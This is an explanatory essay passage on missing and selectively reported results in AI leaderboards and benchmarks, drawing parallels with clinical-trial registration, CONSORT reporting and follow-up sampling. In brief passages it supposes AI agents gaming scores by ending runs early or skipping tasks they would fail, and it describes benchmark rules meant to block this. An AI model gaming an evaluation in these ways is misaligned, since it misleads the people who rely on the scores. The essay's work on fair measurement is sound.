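The panel also wants researchers to estimate in advance how much data will go missing and to set a minimum rate of complete results based on similar past trials. A leaderboard could likewise require graded outcomes for, say, 98 percent of a model's runs before ranking it. The right threshold depends on how close the models' scores are, since the missing 2 percent could still move a score by two points.

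Other recommendations are to record each patient's treatments and characteristics, and to collect information likely to explain why people leave, so that later corrections are possible. For an agent, that information could include the company hosting the model, the length of the run, the reason it ended and a partial log. The panel also suggested choosing investigators with a good record of following up patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Better care must be taken to prevent or account for missing data*. Similarly, a benchmark's organisers could choose hosting companies with few failed calls.

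People who run trials seem to agree with this order of priorities. *Development of guidelines to reduce, handle and report missing data* describes how patient representatives, clinicians and statisticians drew up guidance for palliative care trials. Three of their top five recommendations were about reducing missing data.

The panel listed signs that missing data have ruined a trial, including a share of missing results two to three times the difference in success rates between the groups, unequal losses, and no record of the reasons. The 100-task comparison has all three. Model B is missing 30 percent of its results, which is 2.5 times its listed lead of 12 points. Model A is missing none, and nobody recorded why B skipped its tasks. When two models are one point apart, the first sign appears with only 2 or 3 percent of results missing.

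### Registering tests before the results are in

Careful follow-up doesn't help readers if a company hides the result. Medicine's main defence is registration, which means recording a trial before anyone knows its result. A drug company must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in an application to sell a drug. It must state in advance how it will measure and analyse the outcome, and later submit the results obtained that way.

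In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used FDA files to find what was missing from medical journals. They compared the FDA's records of 74 registered trials, which covered 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients, with the published articles.

| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published, in line with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's view | Not published |
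| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journals, 94 percent of the trials looked positive, but the FDA classed 51 percent as positive. The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, so small size doesn't explain why they weren't published.

The drugs' average benefit over placebo, by the FDA's figures, was 0.31 standard deviations across all the trials and 0.37 across the published ones. In the journal articles, it was 0.41, which is 32 percent above the FDA's figure for all the trials. A little over half of the exaggeration came from missing trials, and the rest came from how the articles presented the published trials. Nine of the 11 conflicting articles omitted the planned main result.

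Registration with the FDA therefore let researchers measure the bias but did not prevent it. For the eight older drugs, the researchers needed FDA reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests. Trial registration requirements began in 2005, and a 2007 US law required companies to report results.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. The share of negative trials that journals reported accurately rose from 11 to 47 percent, and the exaggeration fell from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations. That is encouraging, but it is a before-and-after comparison of a few drugs, and the newer trials were also about three times as large. One drug, vilazodone, still had a public registry number and a journal article listed for each of its two positive trials, but neither for any of its five negative ones. Some of those five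 may have started before registration became routine.

Arena is in much the same position as the FDA, because it holds the votes for every version it tested, including those that developers withdrew. A public register could list each test under a codename when the test begins, and add the developer's name once that developer releases a model. Readers would then know how many versions the developer tested for each published rating.

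But withdrawn versions differ from unpublished trials, because all the trials of one antidepressant test the same drug. A hidden failure is therefore evidence about the pills that patients take. Meta's 27 private versions may have been 27 different models, and a poor score for an early one is weak evidence about the model that users eventually get. Averaging all 27 ratings would underrate the released model if it really was the best. Developers also have good reasons to test unfinished work, such as finding out which changes people like. The Decoder quotes the site's operators as saying that if such tests help developers match people's preferences, "that's a positive thing."

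The medical parallel is closer when all the scores come from the same model. If a developer runs one model on a benchmark ten times, or under ten different settings, all ten scores are evidence about that model. The developer could announce the benchmarks and settings before testing, so that readers would notice any missing score.

### Accounting for every run

A register shows which tests began, but readers also need to know what happened to each one. Clinical trial reports show what happened to patients with a flow diagram from the CONSORT statement, a reporting standard dating from 1996. The diagram starts with how many people the researchers considered, how many they excluded, and why. For each treatment group, it then shows how many people started, how many left and why, and how many were in the final analysis. The figures have to add up, so every patient is accounted for at each step.

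Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, published something close to this for AI agents. Their benchmark has 32 tasks in which an agent tries to make a scientific program run faster, and the score is the average share of running time it saves. In the first version, they needed three runs per task from each of eight agents, or 768 in all. This is what happened to the runs:

| Outcome | Runs |
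| --- | --- |
| Scored | 768 |
| Calls to the model kept failing | 215 |
| The infrastructure cancelled the run | 108 |
| The infrastructure caused an error | 18 |
| Unclear error | 4 |
| Grader's result missing or faulty | 4 |
| Valid, but not among the three most recent | 65 |
| Replaced by a continuation of the same run | 13 |

More than a third of the 1,195 runs have no score, which few readers would guess from a finished ranking. But the table combines all eight agents, so readers can't check whether some lost many more runs than others. A CONSORT diagram would have a separate column for each agent.

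Liu and colleagues write that the choice of runs depended on their timing and status, "never on scores". Keeping the three most recent runs still leaves a loophole, because someone who disliked an agent's results could order more runs until the latest three looked better. The researchers say they scheduled replacements based on which results were missing and whether the models were available, but keeping the first three valid runs would have closed the loophole. Their stricter rule for the second version gives each agent one run per task. A run lost to an outside failure gets a replacement fixed in advance, which counts whatever its result. They also release the failed and replaced runs.

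Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Async-RBench*, set similar rules for testing how agents handle reports that reach them mid-task from helper agents. Their rules allow a run to be repeated only for a documented infrastructure fault, with the same task, model and settings. They forbid leaving out or repeating a run because of a low score, or choosing the best of several valid attempts. They don't count missing scores as zeros, and they report any incomplete average with the number of tasks and runs it includes. But an agent that ends its own run before a report arrives gets zero for handling that report, so it can't improve its average by quitting. The paper doesn't report how many runs were repeated for each agent.

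Rerunning interrupted tests can bias results slightly even when the tester is honest, because long runs are more likely to be interrupted. Suppose an agent solves a task in one hour half the time and fails after six hours the other half. If the server has a 5 percent chance of failing in any hour, 95 percent of the short runs will finish but only 74 percent of the long ones. A tester who repeats every interrupted run until one finishes will record success 56 percent of the time instead of 50 percent.

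Resuming an interrupted run avoids this problem, and Liu and colleagues sometimes did so in their first version. But each continuation started with a fresh eight-hour limit. In an earlier set of 91 continuations, ten took more than eight hours in total. Half of Kimi K3's 32 scored runs were continuations, so it could have had more time than other models. Limiting each continuation to the unused time from the original run would fix this.

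Clear reporting also lets readers judge a disputed rule for themselves. In the second version of Accelerate Bench, the provider's safety system stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's 32 runs. Opus 5.5 scores 59.4 percent if those runs count as failures, 65.6 percent if they are left out, and 65.2 percent if Claude Sonnet 5.5's results for those tasks replace them. The right figure depends on what the score should measure, but Opus 5.5 ranks second in every case, behind Sonnet 5.5 at 67.4 percent. To tie, it would have needed to save an average of 85 percent of the running time on the three stopped tasks, well above its average on the others.

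### Five proposals for Arena

Singh and colleagues ended their audit with five changes that they call urgent and easy to implement. Arena has clearly adopted only one.

| Proposal | Gap it addresses | Position in Arena's 2026 policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish every score permanently, including those of private versions | Withdrawn submissions | Not adopted; developers can still withdraw unreleased models |
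| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Withdrawn submissions | Not adopted; no stated number |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Retired models | Not among the stated rules |
| Give priority to pairs whose results are most uncertain | Pairs that rarely meet | Not adopted; selection is typically uniform |
| List every model removed | Unannounced retirements | Adopted, as a separate public list |

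Publishing every score would let readers see how many versions the developer tried and estimate how much luck raised the winner's rating, though the rating would stay inflated. But developers would have to expose unfinished work, and some might move their tests to a private service, where the public would learn even less. A milder rule would give most of the benefit. When a developer releases a model, Arena could publish the number of related versions the developer tested and the number of votes on each, without their scores, alongside its preliminary label.

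A limit of three versions would reduce the winner's gain from luck. With 3,000 votes each, the best of three identical versions gains about 5 points by chance, compared with 13 for the best of 27. If the versions' true ratings differ, with a standard deviation of 10 points, cutting the number from 27 to three reduces the part of the winner's lead that is luck from 7 points to 3, but users also get a smaller real improvement, 7 points instead of 17. A limit on simultaneous tests is easy to get around, since nine rounds of three still test 27 versions. A limit per released model would be harder to evade, though Arena would have to decide which versions belong to the same release.

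Singh and colleagues suggest retiring the bottom 30 percent of models in each licence group. That would make access to users' questions more equal, but it could remove a proprietary model that is stronger than many open models still in service. It also wouldn't keep old ratings up to date. Keeping a few models from each generation in battles would improve the ranking more, because they would connect old models to new ones. Arena (2026) has kept its own criteria for retirement.

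Prioritizing uncertain pairs would produce more precise ratings from the same number of votes, but users would see the best models less often, which is a problem for a free chat site that depends on their visits. Arena's roughly even schedule is a reasonable compromise if the rating calculation corrects for any unevenness.

Listing the removed models takes almost no effort. A label beside each score would help readers more than a list on another site, and would fulfil the promise in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* to mark retired models.

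### Following up a random sample

Some results will go missing under any rules, but testers can still learn about them by recovering a small random sample. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz described this method in *The Problem of Non-Response in Sample Surveys* (1946). They proposed sending a questionnaire by post, then interviewing a random sample of the people who didn't reply. Because interviews cost much more than letters, Hansen and Hurwitz also worked out how many of each would give the most precise estimate for a given budget.

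The people interviewed stand in for everyone who didn't reply. For a benchmark, the calculation is:

score = (tasks solved so far + missing tasks × success rate in the follow-up) / all tasks

Suppose the tester draws ten of Model B's thirty skipped tasks by lottery and makes B attempt them, and B solves two. Its score is (53 + 30 × 0.2) / 100, or 59 percent. The standard error is:

30 × √((1 − 10/30) × 0.2 × 0.8 / 9) = 3.3 points

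The term 1 − 10/30 is there because a third of the missing results are no longer missing.

Weighting also gave 59 percent, but only by assuming that B's developer had picked the ten original hard tasks at random. The follow-up doesn't require this assumption because the tester chooses the tasks at random. If B had skipped exactly the tasks it would fail, it would probably solve none of the ten follow-up tasks, and the estimate would fall to the correct 53 percent.

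Following up only ten tasks leaves some doubt about which model ranks higher. B would tie with A if it could solve 11 of the thirty, and a random sample of ten would include two or fewer of those 11 tasks 18 percent of the time. If the tester follows up twenty tasks and B solves four, the estimate is still 59 percent, but the standard error falls to 1.6 points. If B were tied with A, it would solve four or fewer of the twenty only about 1 percent of the time.

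The method works only if the follow-up is nearly complete. If the service crashes on four of the ten tasks, each blank stands for three tasks, so the four blanks together add 12 points of uncertainty in the worst case. The National Research Council panel recommended that medical researchers consider following up all or a random sample of the patients who drop out, and noted that they had rarely done so. Follow-up is easier for leaderboards because patients can refuse to take part, while a tester can rerun a model as often as the budget allows, as long as somebody still hosts it.

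Random checks can also uncover missing results that look like ordinary failures. Human reviewers checked 405 randomly chosen Async-RBench runs and agreed with the automatic grader on 96.6 percent of the scored items. Every disagreement came from an infrastructure fault. The researchers then searched the remaining runs for the same kinds of fault, fixed the cause and repeated the affected runs.

Arena could estimate how far retired models' ratings have drifted by following up 20 of them, chosen at random, returning them to battles and collecting 1,000 new votes for each. If the true drift varied between models with a standard deviation of 15 points, the estimate of average drift would have a standard error of about 4 points. The average would show whether old ratings are generally too high or too low but, like weighting, it would not give the correct ranks of the other retired models.

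To correct its ranking, Arena would have to bring back every retired model that it can still run. Collecting 1,000 votes for each of the 205 models that had nearly stopped appearing in 2025 would take at most 205,000 votes, or 0.25% of the 82 million that Arena has counted. Even then, each new rating would have a standard error of about 11 points. Keeping the old models running would probably be harder than collecting the votes, and some proprietary models may no longer exist outside their developers' archives.

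Withdrawn versions need less new testing, because Arena already has their votes. Arena could show an outside auditor the records of a random sample of private tests, and the auditor could publish averages without naming anyone. Arena could also calculate two ratings for each released model, one from votes cast during private testing and one from votes cast after release. The average drop from the first rating to the second across many models would estimate how much selection had inflated the scores, provided that the questions and the model had not changed in between.

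Developers may object to any use of results they have withdrawn. Medical researchers face the same difficulty, and the panel advised them to follow up only people who have not withdrawn consent, and to explain at enrolment why later results matter. A leaderboard can go further by making a confidential audit a condition of private testing, so that developers agree to it before they see a score.
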